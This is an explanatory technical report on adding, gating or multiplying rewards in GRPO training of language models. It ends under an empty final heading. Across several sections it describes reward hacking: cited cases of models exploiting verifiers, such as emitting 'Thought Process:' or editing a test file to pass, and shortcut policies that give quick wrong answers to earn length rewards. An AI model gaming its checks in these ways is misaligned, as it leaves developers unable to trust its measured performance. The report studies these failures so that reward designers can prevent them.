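# Adding or Multiplying Rewards in Reinforcement Learning, and the Shortcuts That Added Terms Invite

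## Rewards, policies and secondary objectives

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act, giving its behaviour a score, called the *reward*, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of language models use it for mathematics, programming and other work where a program can check the answer. They often reward both a correct answer and some further quality, such as brevity, sound reasoning, use of evidence or variety. Training requires a single number, so a formula combines the two scores, usually by adding or multiplying them. The choice matters because under a sum a model can earn part of the reward with wrong answers, and training may then make those wrong answers more common.

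### How a reward changes a model

The model being trained is the *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next step in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the question plus the text the model has produced so far, and the step is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes generation as adding one token at a time until the model emits an end marker or reaches its token limit. One complete sampled answer is a *rollout*. The reward is usually one number for the entire rollout, so a long derivation with a slip in its last line gets the same score as a wrong guess.

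Most current training methods turn that number into learning through the *policy gradient*. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents it as a product of two things, the direction in which to move the model's parameters so that the sampled text becomes more likely, and a number for how good the text was:

change in parameters ∝ A × (direction that makes this rollout more likely)

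The rollout becomes more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative, and a larger absolute value of A produces a larger change.

The raw reward could serve as A, but it makes learning noisy. Suppose every answer scored either 10 or 11. Each update would push up the probability of the sampled answer, only slightly more for an 11 than for a 10, so the model would be slow to learn which kind is better. Subtracting a *baseline*, an estimate of the typical reward, solves this because the 11s are then pushed up and the 10s down. The difference between the reward and the baseline is the *advantage*. A baseline that does not depend on the particular answer leaves the average update unchanged, since probabilities must sum to one. For the same reason, adding a constant to every reward has no effect on what the model learns. An answer with a positive advantage scored above the baseline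 but may still be wrong.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), gets its baseline cheaply. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, typically trains a second model of comparable size just to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO instead samples a group of G rollouts for the same question (64 in the original experiments) and uses their mean reward. It then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group:

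A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Every token of rollout i receives the same advantage A_i. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and two of eight rollouts of a question are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

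The division removes the scale of the rewards. Two rollouts with rewards of 0 and 1 get advantages of −1 and +1, and two rollouts with rewards of 0 and 0.01 get practically the same advantages. A very small secondary reward can therefore produce a full-sized update whenever the rollouts in a group don't differ in any larger reward.

Some implementations, such as Liu and colleagues' Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), omit the division by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always or nearly never solves. With one correct rollout in eight, the division triples the advantages; with four in eight, it only doubles them. However, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that the questions which lose weight without the division include the hardest ones, where a single lucky solution may be the most useful signal in the batch. *Reinforcement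 Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports that dropping the division raised its results by 0.06 on average across tasks with one Llama model, and the rest of its experiments omit it. The two versions treat small differences in reward very differently, so readers of any experiment on combined rewards need to know which one it used.

### Answers that a program can check

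The correctness part of the reward comes from a *verifier*, the program or model that decides whether an answer is correct. Training against one is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the usual setup for mathematics, in which the model puts its final answer in a marked box and a program extracts it, returning 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. For code, the verifier runs the model's code against a set of tests.

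Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, explain that such a reward is appealing because it takes little compute and needs no human annotation, and because many researchers have assumed that it is hard to game. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report that made this kind of training popular, gives the last reason for DeepSeek's choice. It says that the company avoided neural reward models on reasoning tasks because models learned to exploit them in large-scale training.

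Some verifiers are simple rules, and others are language models that judge an answer against a reference. A *process reward model* scores the individual steps of a solution, with or without its final answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists hybrids, which run tests first and then use a learned judge to assess style, explanation or safety. Such a hybrid already measures more than correctness, so its designers have to decide how much the judge's score should count when the tests fail.

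### Why developers want more than correctness

A verifier that returns 0 or 1 does not measure how the model reached its answer. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes the standard criticism that a correct answer of 50 tokens earns the same reward as a correct answer of 2,000. The developer cares about the difference because extra tokens cost money and take time to generate.

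Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, treats this as a general weakness of incomplete rewards. When many answers tie for the best score, training can settle on any of them, including ones the developer would immediately dislike. Xu calls the result a "clever slacker", a model that gets the facts right but ignores the requested format, or that finds the answer by a shortcut and writes a plausible derivation afterwards.

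A reward for correctness alone does not depend on length, so it does not by itself explain why answers grow so long in training. Liu and colleagues trace part of the growth to another detail of GRPO. The standard version averages the update over the tokens of each rollout, so a wrong answer receives a smaller penalty per token when it is long. Details like this can affect length when the reward does not, so a developer who wants short answers has to make the reward depend on length.

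The obvious remedy is to add a second score. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results, lists format and length rewards beside accuracy as the usual components. DeepSeek added a format reward to the accuracy reward with equal weight. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) describes a similar scheme, in which a correct answer earns 1.1 if it is in the right format and 1.0 if it isn't. A wrong answer in the wrong format earns 0, but one in the right format earns 0.1, so the model can be rewarded for a wrong answer.

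In that scheme the format bonus is probably close to harmless. A model can learn the format quickly, and once every rollout has it, the bonus is a constant that cancels when the group mean is subtracted. A length term keeps pushing the model toward shorter answers throughout training, because almost any answer could be a little shorter and so the rollouts in a group keep differing in length.

### The notation and a running example

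The *correctness reward* c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The *secondary reward* s is a score between 0 and 1 for something other than correctness. The *weight* w sets how much the secondary reward counts. The simplest way to combine the two rewards is the *additive reward* c + ws. The alternatives are to multiply c and s, or to give s only when c is 1.

The running example is a mathematics model whose developer also rewards brevity. The secondary reward falls linearly with length, s = 1 − ℓ/L, where ℓ is the number of tokens in the answer and L is the limit, here 2,500. Lee and colleagues use a length score of this shape. A 50-token answer has s = 0.98 and a 2,000-token answer has s = 0.20, whether the answer is right or wrong.

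Many developers write the length term as a penalty instead, for example c − wℓ/L. Since ℓ/L = 1 − s, this reward equals c + ws − w, and the constant −w disappears when GRPO subtracts the group mean. The penalty therefore has the same effect on training as an additive bonus for short answers.

The example contains a *shortcut policy*, which collects the secondary reward without solving the task. The model skips the working, writes down some number in 50 tokens and stops. The answer is wrong, so it earns c = 0, but its brevity earns s = 0.98. With w = 0.5 the sum is 0.49 on every question, however hard, while a 2,000-token attempt that fails earns only 0.10. Whether the shortcut also earns more than trying to solve the question depends on the weight and on how often such attempts succeed. The shortcut is attractive because its reward is reliable, since the model can be brief even on questions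 it cannot solve.

### Reward hacking, and where the fault can lie

*Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward while the intended result stalls or gets worse. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It compares a *proxy* reward, which training optimizes, with the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants. The pair is hackable if the two rewards rank at least two policies in opposite orders.

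Skalse and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each, while the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. Cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 on the proxy but is worth 2 to the owner. They then prove that if every possible policy is allowed, including randomized ones, a proxy is unhackable only in trivial cases, such as when a reward is constant or when the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

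That theorem does not imply that a given training run will find the bad policy, only that one could. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a more practical threshold, counting reward hacking only when the optimized policy does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. The broader definition above also counts stalls, where the measured reward keeps rising after the true reward has stopped, which is already a failure for a developer paying for the training.

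When a model with two rewards goes wrong, the fault can lie in three places, and they call for different repairs.

The first is the verifier, which may get c wrong, and the fix is a better verifier. It can reject correct answers. For example, a program that compares strings may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites mathematically identical to the reference answer. The verifier can also accept wrong answers, which is more dangerous when the model can learn what triggers the mistake. The survey reports an experiment by Zhao's group in which the verifier was a language model that tended to accept phrases that typically open a piece of reasoning. After training, 94.26% of the outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

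The secondary score s can also be faulty, and no formula for combining it with the main reward can make it measure the right thing. A developer who wants sound reasoning may score it with a process reward model, but that model's scores may depend more on how good the reasoning looks than on its logic. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers trained a policy against one such model with GRPO, rephrasing the policy's answers eliminated 43% of the gain in reward. If s had measured validity, rephrasing should have made little difference.

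The running example can go wrong without either of these faults. Suppose the verifier is perfect, so c is always right, and the secondary score s is based on an exact token count. The quick wrong guess still earns 0.49, because it is short and the sum rewards shortness regardless of c. The fault comes from adding the two scores, so improving either one won't fix it. Giving the wrong guess an s of 0.98 is not a mistake, even if brevity is worthless in a wrong answer, because s is meant to measure only length and does so accurately.

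This third fault, the main subject of what follows, is easy to introduce by accident. Xu recommends a length penalty as a tie-breaker, so that the shortest of the answers with the same accuracy reward scores best. Developers want this when the tied answers are correct (c = 1), but wrong answers also tie, at c = 0, and an additive penalty then favours the shortest wrong answer. Lee and colleagues compared eleven reward formulas under identical training conditions and found that those with a continuous length penalty on wrong answers consistently led to collapse, with the model writing too little to reason effectively. Rewarding brevity only on correct answers removed that cause, although one of their two runs with such a reward also collapsed.

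## What sums, products and gates each prefer

More than one formula can withhold the brevity reward from wrong answers, and the choice affects which behaviour earns most. Three formulas matter here:

- the additive reward, c + ws
- the *bare product*, cs
- the *gated bonus*, c(1 + ws)

With w = 0.3, they give these rewards to the four most extreme kinds of answer:

| Answer | c + 0.3s | cs | c(1 + 0.3s) |
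|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, s = 1 | 1.3 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Correct, s = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong, s = 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, s = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### How the formulas are related

Multiplying out the gated bonus gives c + wcs, which is the additive reward with s replaced by cs. The additive reward is larger by ws(1 − c), which is zero for correct answers and ws for wrong ones, so switching from the sum to the gated bonus changes only the reward for wrong answers. The bare product gives wrong answers no reward either, but it also gives no reward to correct answers with s = 0.

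Correctness can also be scored on a scale from 0 to 1. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training language models, gives a more general rule, R + g(R) × (the sum of the secondary rewards). Here R is the main reward, and the gate g(R) is close to zero for a wrong answer and grows as the answer improves. Setting g(c) = wc gives the gated bonus. For a search agent that worked, R was F1, a score between 0 and 1 for the overlap between the model's answer and the reference, and the gate was F1 × sigmoid(F1), where the sigmoid function maps any number to between 0 and 1. An answer with an F1 of 0 gets none of the secondary rewards, a partly correct one with an F1 of 0.3 gets 17% of them, and a perfect one gets 73%.

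Penalties need more care inside a gate than in a sum. The length penalty c − wℓ/L is the additive reward minus the constant w, which has no effect on training. But if the developer multiplies the penalty by correctness, the constant no longer drops out:

c(1 − wℓ/L) = c(1 − w + ws) = (1 − w) × c × (1 + (w/(1 − w))s)

This is a gated bonus with a larger weight, w/(1 − w) instead of w. A penalty of 0.5 becomes a bonus weight of 1, and a penalty of 0.9 becomes a weight of 9. At w = 1 the formula is cs. So adding a constant to s doesn't change the ranking in a sum, but in a product it changes how much s counts.

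*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) uses a rescaled gated bonus, c(1 + ws)/(1 + w) in this report's notation. Dividing by 1 + w keeps the reward between 0 and 1. At w = 0 the reward depends only on correctness, and as w grows it approaches the product cs.

A gate can also let wrong answers earn reward if the quantity it multiplies is above zero for them. In *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) trained a medical question-answering model with a base reward multiplied by 1 + φ, where φ runs from −1 to +1 and measures how well the retrieved evidence supports the answer's claims. They multiplied so that a high evidence score could not make up for a wrong answer. However, about 17% of the base reward is for format, and any answer of at least 80 characters earns all of it. A wrong answer that shares no words with the reference can therefore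 have a base reward of about 0.17, which full evidence support raises to 0.33. A separate format penalty can lower this total, but such an answer can avoid the penalty.

### Ranking answers and ranking policies

If w is below 1, the additive reward ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, because a correct answer earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most w. This guarantees that correctness comes first only when comparing single answers. Training adjusts a policy, which answers a hard question correctly only some of the time, so the relevant quantity is the policy's expected reward, the average over all the answers it produces. Skalse and colleagues also rank policies this way. Below, a formula "prefers" the policy to which it gives the higher expected reward.

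Suppose w = 0.3 and the question is hard. An honest policy works through the problem, is right 10% of the time, and averages s = 0.5 on both right and wrong answers. A shortcut policy is always wrong and always has s = 1. Under the sum, the honest policy gets 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the shortcut gets 0.30, so the shortcut scores higher, even though any single correct answer would outscore any wrong one. Under the gated bonus, the honest policy gets 0.10 × 1.15 = 0.115 and the shortcut gets 0.

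On an easier question, where the honest policy is right 70% of the time, the sum gives it 0.85 against 0.30 for the shortcut. The same formula with the same weight is harmless on one question and harmful on another. The honest policy wins under the sum when its accuracy is greater than

w × (s of the shortcut − average s of the honest policy)

which is 0.15 in this example. In the running example of the brief mathematics model, the threshold is 0.5 × (0.98 − 0.20) = 0.39. On a question that the model solves one time in four, the sum prefers guessing. A smaller weight lowers the threshold, but as long as the shortcut has the higher s, the threshold is never zero.

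Li and colleagues study the same comparison in a small mathematical model where both rewards are 0 or 1. In its simplest version, no answer can earn both. The shortcut always earns the secondary reward, and the honest action earns the correctness reward with probability ρ. If the two rewards count equally, the shortcut has an expected total of 1 and the honest action ρ, so the shortcut scores higher unless the honest action always succeeds. The result holds for any formula that treats the two rewards alike and values one success above none. It also holds when some answers can earn both rewards, as long as not all do and the honest action sometimes fails.

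Whether this is reward hacking depends on what the developer wants. Li and colleagues call it *multi-reward hacking* when the policy with the highest combined reward has a lower true reward than some policy that the combined reward ranks lower. If the developer cares only about correctness, preferring the shortcut is hacking whenever ρ is above zero. If the developer values a short wrong answer at w, the honest action is better only when ρ is above w. On harder questions, where ρ is below w, the shortcut is the better policy by the developer's own standard. The objection to the sum therefore assumes that brevity is worth little in a wrong answer. That seems right for most uses of a mathematics model, but a developer should decide it deliberately, since the formula assigns brevity a value either way.

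### How much accuracy the best policy can give up

These examples compare two policies, but knowing how bad the preferred policy can be is more useful to a developer. Suppose a policy with accuracy P is attainable on some prompt, and let p be the accuracy of the policy with the highest expected reward.

Under the sum, the accurate policy earns at least P, since s is never negative. The best policy earns at most p + w, since s is never above 1. The best policy must earn at least as much as the accurate one, so p + w ≥ P, and therefore

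p ≥ P − w

Under the gated bonus, the accurate policy again earns at least P. The best policy earns at most p(1 + w), because only its correct answers earn anything and none of them earns more than 1 + w. Therefore

p ≥ P/(1 + w)

For w = 0.3, the guarantees are:

| Attainable accuracy P | Sum: best policy has at least | Gated bonus: best policy has at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | no guarantee | 0.077 |
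| 0.30 | no guarantee | 0.231 |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.538 |
| 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.769 |

The sum can reduce accuracy by up to w on any prompt, so it guarantees no minimum accuracy once P is below w. The gated bonus can reduce accuracy by at most a fraction w/(1 + w) of what is attainable, or 23% here. The two guarantees are fairly close on easy prompts. On hard prompts, where developers usually hope training will help, the gated bonus keeps most of a small success rate, while the sum could lose all of it.

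Neither bound can be improved without knowing more about the available policies. Suppose one policy is 70% accurate and always has s = 0, while another is slightly more than 40% accurate and always has s = 1. With w = 0.3, the less accurate policy gets the higher sum. In practice the loss in accuracy may be much smaller, because the available short answers may be nearly as accurate as the long ones, or too inaccurate for their brevity to make up for it.

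The bounds also assume that the model can learn a separate way of answering for each prompt. If it must use one policy for all prompts, the bounds hold only for accuracy averaged over them. The bounds also describe the policy with the highest expected reward, which training may not find.

Some weights are unsafe even with a gate. The policy with the highest reward may lose half of the attainable accuracy at w = 1 and nine tenths at w = 9. The reward c(1 − 0.9ℓ/L) has a weight of 9, though a developer may think of it as a correctness reward with a length penalty.

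### The trade inside a bare product

The floor P/(1 + w) falls toward zero as w grows, and the bare product has no such floor. For example, a policy with an accuracy of 0.9 and an average s of 0.6 on its correct answers scores 0.54 under the product, while a briefer policy with an accuracy of 0.7 and an average s of 0.9 scores 0.63. The product therefore ranks the briefer policy higher, even though it is 20 points less accurate. The gated bonus with w = 0.3 gives them 1.06 and 0.89, which ranks the more accurate policy higher. This ranking would reverse only if w were above about 2.2.

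The product guarantees only that the best policy's accuracy is at least P times the average s of the accurate policy's correct answers. If the accurate policy is always verbose and s is close to zero, this guaranteed minimum is also close to zero.

The product is nevertheless popular, partly because it has no weight to tune. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a model to repair faulty programs. They multiplied a correctness reward, which was 1 if the repaired program passed its tests and 0 otherwise, by the score of a *discriminator*, a second model that estimated the probability that a human had written the repair. They argue that multiplying naturally puts correctness first and so needs no weighting coefficient. This holds for any single repair, since one that fails gets no reward however human it looks. But a policy's expected reward is its pass rate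 times the average discriminator score of the repairs that pass, so a 10% relative fall in the pass rate is offset by a rise of about 11% in that average. This trade-off is fixed, and a developer who wants correctness to count for more has no weight to adjust.

In their experiments, the choice between adding and multiplying the two rewards made little difference on program repair but a large difference on an arithmetic task whose verifier was deliberately flawed, so that the model could pass by editing the test file. The discriminator learned to recognize such answers, and the bare product reduced their reward toward zero, whereas under the sum they still kept the verifier's reward. The gated bonus would have shared the sum's weakness, because an answer with c = 1 and s = 0 earns 1 under both. If the verifier may be wrong and its mistakes can be detected from s, the developer may want a low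 s to cancel the whole reward, which only the bare product allows.

With a trusted verifier, the same property discards good answers. *HMPO* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a method for shortening the reasoning of large models, multiplies correctness by a length score that depends on the median length of the correct rollouts in the group. A correct answer shorter than the median scores between 0.8 and 1, and any other correct answer scores 0, the same as a wrong one. If only one rollout in the group is correct, as tends to happen on questions the model rarely gets right, its own length is the median, so it scores 0.

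Zheng and colleagues defend the product by arguing that a sum still gives a long correct answer a reward of 1, which makes the push for brevity less direct. In their test on a 9-billion-parameter model, the product averaged 82.80% accuracy over five benchmarks and the "additive" version 80.83%. But their length score is already zero for wrong answers, so adding it to correctness gives c + cs, the gated bonus with w = 1. The experiment therefore compares a bare product with a gated bonus. The product's two-point lead is evidence that the missing floor is not fatal, although it comes from one reported figure for each version, taken after 16 training steps. With the product, accuracy on one mathematics benchmark fell sharply after step 20. A reward without a floor permits such a fall, but strong pressure for brevity might have caused one under the gated bonus too.

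Li and colleagues obtained a very different result. They set s to 1 for answers under 200 tokens and 0 for the rest, and rewarded the smaller of c and s, which for scores of 0 and 1 is the same as their product. They measured pass@4, the share of questions for which at least one of four sampled answers is correct:

| Training reward | pass@4, 1.7B model | pass@4, 4B model | Correct and short, 1.7B | Correct and short, 4B |
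|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.043 | 0.118 |
| Smaller of c and s | 0.142 | 0.219 | 0.125 | 0.205 |
| Gated bonus, w = 1 | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.164 | 0.332 |

Models trained on the product ended up writing answers of nine tokens on average. The missing floor does not fully explain this, because training did not maximize the product. The product's expected value is exactly the share of answers that are both correct and short, and models trained with the gated bonus have a higher share than models trained on the product.

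This is probably because the untrained models gave answers that were both correct and short less than 1% of the time. Under the product, a long correct solution earned nothing, so the models could not first learn to solve the problems and then learn to shorten their solutions. Zheng and colleagues started from a model that already solved most of its benchmark problems, and they tied their length limit to the length of its correct answers. A bare product is probably much safer in that situation.

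### Adding logarithms

One well-known proposal is written as a sum but behaves like a product. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) try to make a model both helpful and harmless, using a separate learned reward model for each property. Each reward model learns from pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one. Subtracting the second response's score from the first's and applying the sigmoid function σ estimates the probability that people would prefer the first. The scores have no upper limit, so adding them lets a very high score on one property make up for a poor score on the other.

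Wang and colleagues first choose a reference response for each prompt and each property. A response counts as "good" on a property if people would prefer it to the reference, which has the estimated probability σ(r − r_ref), where r and r_ref are the two scores. The new reward is the logarithm of that probability, added up over the properties:

u = log σ(r_A − r_A,ref) + log σ(r_B − r_B,ref) = log p_A + log p_B = log(p_A × p_B)

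Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the numbers inside them. If the judgments of the two properties are independent for a given prompt and response, then p_A × p_B is the probability that the response is good on both, so the sum of logs acts as a logical AND.

In their example, one response has a 0.9 chance of being good on each of two properties, and another has a 0.45 chance on one and 0.99 on the other. Each response's raw scores add up to about 4.39 above the references, so a plain sum ranks the two equally. The products of the probabilities are 0.81 and 0.45, so the balanced response scores 1.8 times as high when they are multiplied.

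That factor directly affects the trained model. Wang and colleagues train with a penalty for moving away from the original model. In theory, the best policy under such a penalty multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(u/γ), where γ is the strength of the penalty. With γ = 1 and u = log(p_A × p_B), the multiplier is p_A × p_B. The logarithm also removes most of the incentive to polish a response that is already good. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the original model, and their chances of beating the reference are 0.99 and 0.999. Training on the raw score makes the second about ten times as likely as the first, while training on the transformed score makes it only 1.01 times as likely.

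Wang and colleagues tested the method on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. They counted a response as a success if a separate, larger evaluator scored it above the original model's median on both properties. The transformed sum did better than the best weighted sum of raw scores at every strength of the penalty. Part of the gain came from less reward hacking, but the method also did better when the trained model had barely moved from the original and there was little hacking to prevent. Wang and colleagues attribute that part of the gain mainly to the transformed sum working like a logical AND. In a separate test on helpfulness alone, subtracting the reference and taking the log-sigmoid improved the results only when used together.

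A soft AND of this kind treats the two properties alike, so it is not a correctness gate. A response with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 still scores lower than one with 0.7 and 0.9, as it would under the bare product. The formula also cannot handle a verifier score of exactly 0, since the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. It suits graded scores where neither property has priority.

The sum of logs and the product always rank two single responses in the same order, but their averages can rank two policies differently. Suppose one policy always produces responses with a product of 0.4, while another produces 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half. The uneven policy has the higher average product (0.5 against 0.4), but the steady policy has the higher average logarithm (−0.92 against −1.20). The logarithm penalizes very poor responses heavily, which fits the aim of Wang and colleagues to improve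 the worst outputs first.

### Averaging before or after multiplying

The reversal happens because averaging and taking logarithms give different results in different orders. The same is true of averaging and multiplying. Consider two policies that are each right half the time, and short half the time:

- Policy A is short (s = 1) when it is right and long (s = 0) when it is wrong.
- Policy B is long when it is right and short when it is wrong.

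Policies A and B both have an average c of 0.5 and an average s of 0.5. The sum with w = 0.3 gives each of them 0.65, because the average of a sum depends only on the two separate averages. It therefore doesn't favour A, whose correct answers are the short ones. The average of cs is 0.5 for A and 0 for B, so the gated bonus gives them 0.65 and 0.50. Multiplying the two averages instead gives 0.25 for both. The average product minus the product of the averages is the covariance of c and s, which measures how much they rise and fall together. It is +0.25 for A and −0.25 for B.

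In reinforcement learning with several objectives, *AETDICE* (2026) distinguishes the *expected scalarized return*, which combines the rewards of each outcome and then averages the results, from the *scalarized expected return*, which averages each reward first and then combines the averages. The two are equal for a weighted sum but can differ for any nonlinear formula. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) shows that a user with the same nonlinear formula can prefer different policies depending on the order. It recommends combining the averages when the user benefits from many runs taken together, and combining each outcome first when the user depends on a single run. Someone who asks a model one question is in the second situation, because short answers to other people's questions do not improve the one answer they get.

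A correctness gate has to work on each answer separately. Multiplying the mean accuracy and mean length tracked during training gives the scalarized expected return, which is the same for policies A and B. The two policies differ in the share of answers that are both correct and short, a measure that Li and colleagues report.

*It's a matter of timescale* (2026) describes combining the rewards at every step and then adding up the results. This works when the combined reward at a single step is meaningful by itself, such as when one action is dangerous, but it combines the rewards too early for a gate on the final answer. Suppose a solution has ten steps, each with a quality score, and the verifier gives 0 until the last step, where it gives 1. Multiplying at each step turns the first nine quality scores into 0, even though the answer is correct. To reward good steps in correct solutions,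 the developer has to wait for the verifier's result and then multiply the total quality score by it.

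## How wrong answers come to be reinforced

Training may never reach the policy with the highest expected reward. Each update is small and based on the few rollouts in a group, and it can make a wrong answer more likely even when a better policy would earn far more. This happens most easily when the group contains no correct answer.

### When every answer in the group is wrong

Suppose a model tries a hard question four times and fails each time, which makes an *all-wrong group*. The secondary scores are 1 for a quick guess, 0.5 for each of two medium-length attempts, and 0 for an attempt that runs to the token limit. The table lists the advantages in that order, with and without GRPO's division by the standard deviation:

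| Reward formula | Rewards | Advantages with division | Advantages without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, w = 0.3 | 0.30, 0.15, 0.15, 0 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 | +0.15, 0, 0, −0.15 |
| Sum, w = 0.01 | 0.010, 0.005, 0.005, 0 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 | +0.005, 0, 0, −0.005 |
| Gated bonus, any w | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Under the sum, the quick guess has a positive advantage, so training makes every token in it more likely. The longest attempt becomes less likely, even if it was nearly right. Under the gated bonus, the model learns nothing from this group.

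With the division, the weight makes no difference. In an all-wrong group the reward is just ws, so w cancels:

A_i = (ws_i − w × mean(s)) / (w × std(s)) = (s_i − mean(s)) / std(s)

Implementations usually add a small constant ε to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. *APR* (2026), a paper on length penalties, points out that the weight cancels only while w × std(s) is much larger than ε. With ε = 0.0001, the quick guess still has an advantage of 1.38 at w = 0.01, and the advantage drops to 0.37 only when w falls to about 0.0001. Lowering the weight as a precaution therefore gives almost no protection in these groups.

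The resulting updates can be as large as those for a correct answer. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong, seven have the same length, and one is 100 tokens shorter. In the running example with w = 0.3, the shorter answer gets an advantage of about +2.6, almost the same as the only correct answer in a group of eight would get if the reward were correctness alone.

Lee and colleagues go further and claim that the advantages grow without limit as the lengths in an all-wrong group converge. This conflicts with their own calculation for two rollouts, which gives advantages of +1 and −1 however small the difference in length. The differences from the mean shrink along with the standard deviation, so their ratio stays bounded. The danger is that a trivial difference in length produces a normal-sized update.

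The same thing happens with rewards that have nothing to do with length. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a model that recommends items and is rewarded by the share of responders who named them. If only one list in a group scores above zero, it gets the same advantage whether one of 40 responders named the matching item or all 40 did. One training run with this reward diverged after about 850 steps. Another, with a different model and a control on length, trained normally, so the effect doesn't always ruin training.

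If a learned judge supplies s, the small differences may also be mostly noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that omitting the division improved both quality and diversity when the reward came from a learned preference model, but made little difference when the reward was sparse and free of noise. A correctness reward from a good verifier is sparse and free of noise, but if a judge's score is added to it, groups with only wrong answers train the model on the judge's noise.

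In the version of GRPO without the division, lowering the weight works as a developer would expect. The push toward the quick guess is 30 times weaker at w = 0.01 than at w = 0.3. The push remains, but updates from groups with correct answers can now outweigh it.

Reinforcing one wrong guess may not matter much by itself, since the next question has a different answer. But the reinforced guesses on many questions are all short, so training can teach the model to be brief in general, even on questions it could have solved with more work.

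### How often groups are all wrong

If each rollout is correct with probability p, independently of the others, all G rollouts are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G:

| Accuracy on the question | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 20% | 17% | 3% | under 0.001% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.002% | practically never |

At 5% accuracy, about two-thirds of groups of eight answers contain no correct answer. Larger groups make this rarer but take more compute to generate.

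How often a group of answers is mostly or entirely wrong depends on the model's accuracy on that question, so its average accuracy over the training set can be misleading. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model with about 70% accuracy will still produce a fair number of mostly wrong groups. If every question had a 70% success rate, a group of 16 would be all wrong about four times in a billion. But if the model gets three quarters of the questions right 92% of the time and the rest only 4% of the time, its average is still 70%, but 13% of its groups are all wrong.

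A feedback loop is also possible. If shorter answers are less accurate, training on brevity produces more groups in which every answer is wrong, and those groups push the model further toward brevity. With eight rollouts per group, a fall in accuracy from 20% to 5% raises the share of all-wrong groups from 17% to 66%.

### When some answers are correct

A correct answer in the group doesn't remove the pressure on wrong ones. Take one correct answer with s = 0.5 and three wrong answers with s = 1, 0.5 and 0. With w = 0.3 and the division, the results are:

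| Answer | Reward under the sum | Advantage under the sum | Advantage under the gated bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, s = 0.5 | 1.15 | +1.68 | +1.73 |
| Wrong, s = 1 | 0.30 | −0.22 | −0.58 |
| Wrong, s = 0.5 | 0.15 | −0.56 | −0.58 |
| Wrong, s = 0 | 0 | −0.90 | −0.58 |

The sum penalizes the shortest wrong answer only a quarter as much as the longest, while the gated bonus penalizes all three equally. The size of this difference depends on the weight, because most of the standard deviation comes from the gap between right and wrong answers. At w = 0.01, the three wrong answers would have advantages between −0.57 and −0.59. A small weight therefore nearly removes the bias toward short wrong answers in mixed groups, but doesn't reduce it in groups where every answer is wrong.

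With a larger weight or fewer correct answers, a wrong answer can even get a positive advantage in a mixed group. Its reward under the sum is ws_i, and the group's mean reward is the share of correct answers plus w times the mean of s. The wrong answer is therefore above the baseline when

w × (s_i − mean(s)) > share of correct answers in the group

This is close to the earlier threshold for preferring a shortcut policy, but with the group's averages in place of the honest policy's. Suppose a group of eight has one correct answer with s = 0.2, one wrong quick guess with s = 1, and six other wrong answers with s = 0.2. With w = 0.3, the correct answer gets an advantage of +2.57, the quick guess +0.26, and the other wrong answers −0.47 each. Training then makes both the correct answer and the quick guess more likely.

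In a mixed group of G answers, the share of correct answers is at least 1/G. If w is below 1/G (0.125 for a group of eight), a wrong answer can have a positive advantage only in an all-wrong group. The familiar condition that w be less than 1 is much weaker, since it only ensures that correct answers outscore wrong ones. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) similarly observes that its own added term is too small to reverse the order of rewards but can still have a large effect on the advantages.

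### When every answer is correct

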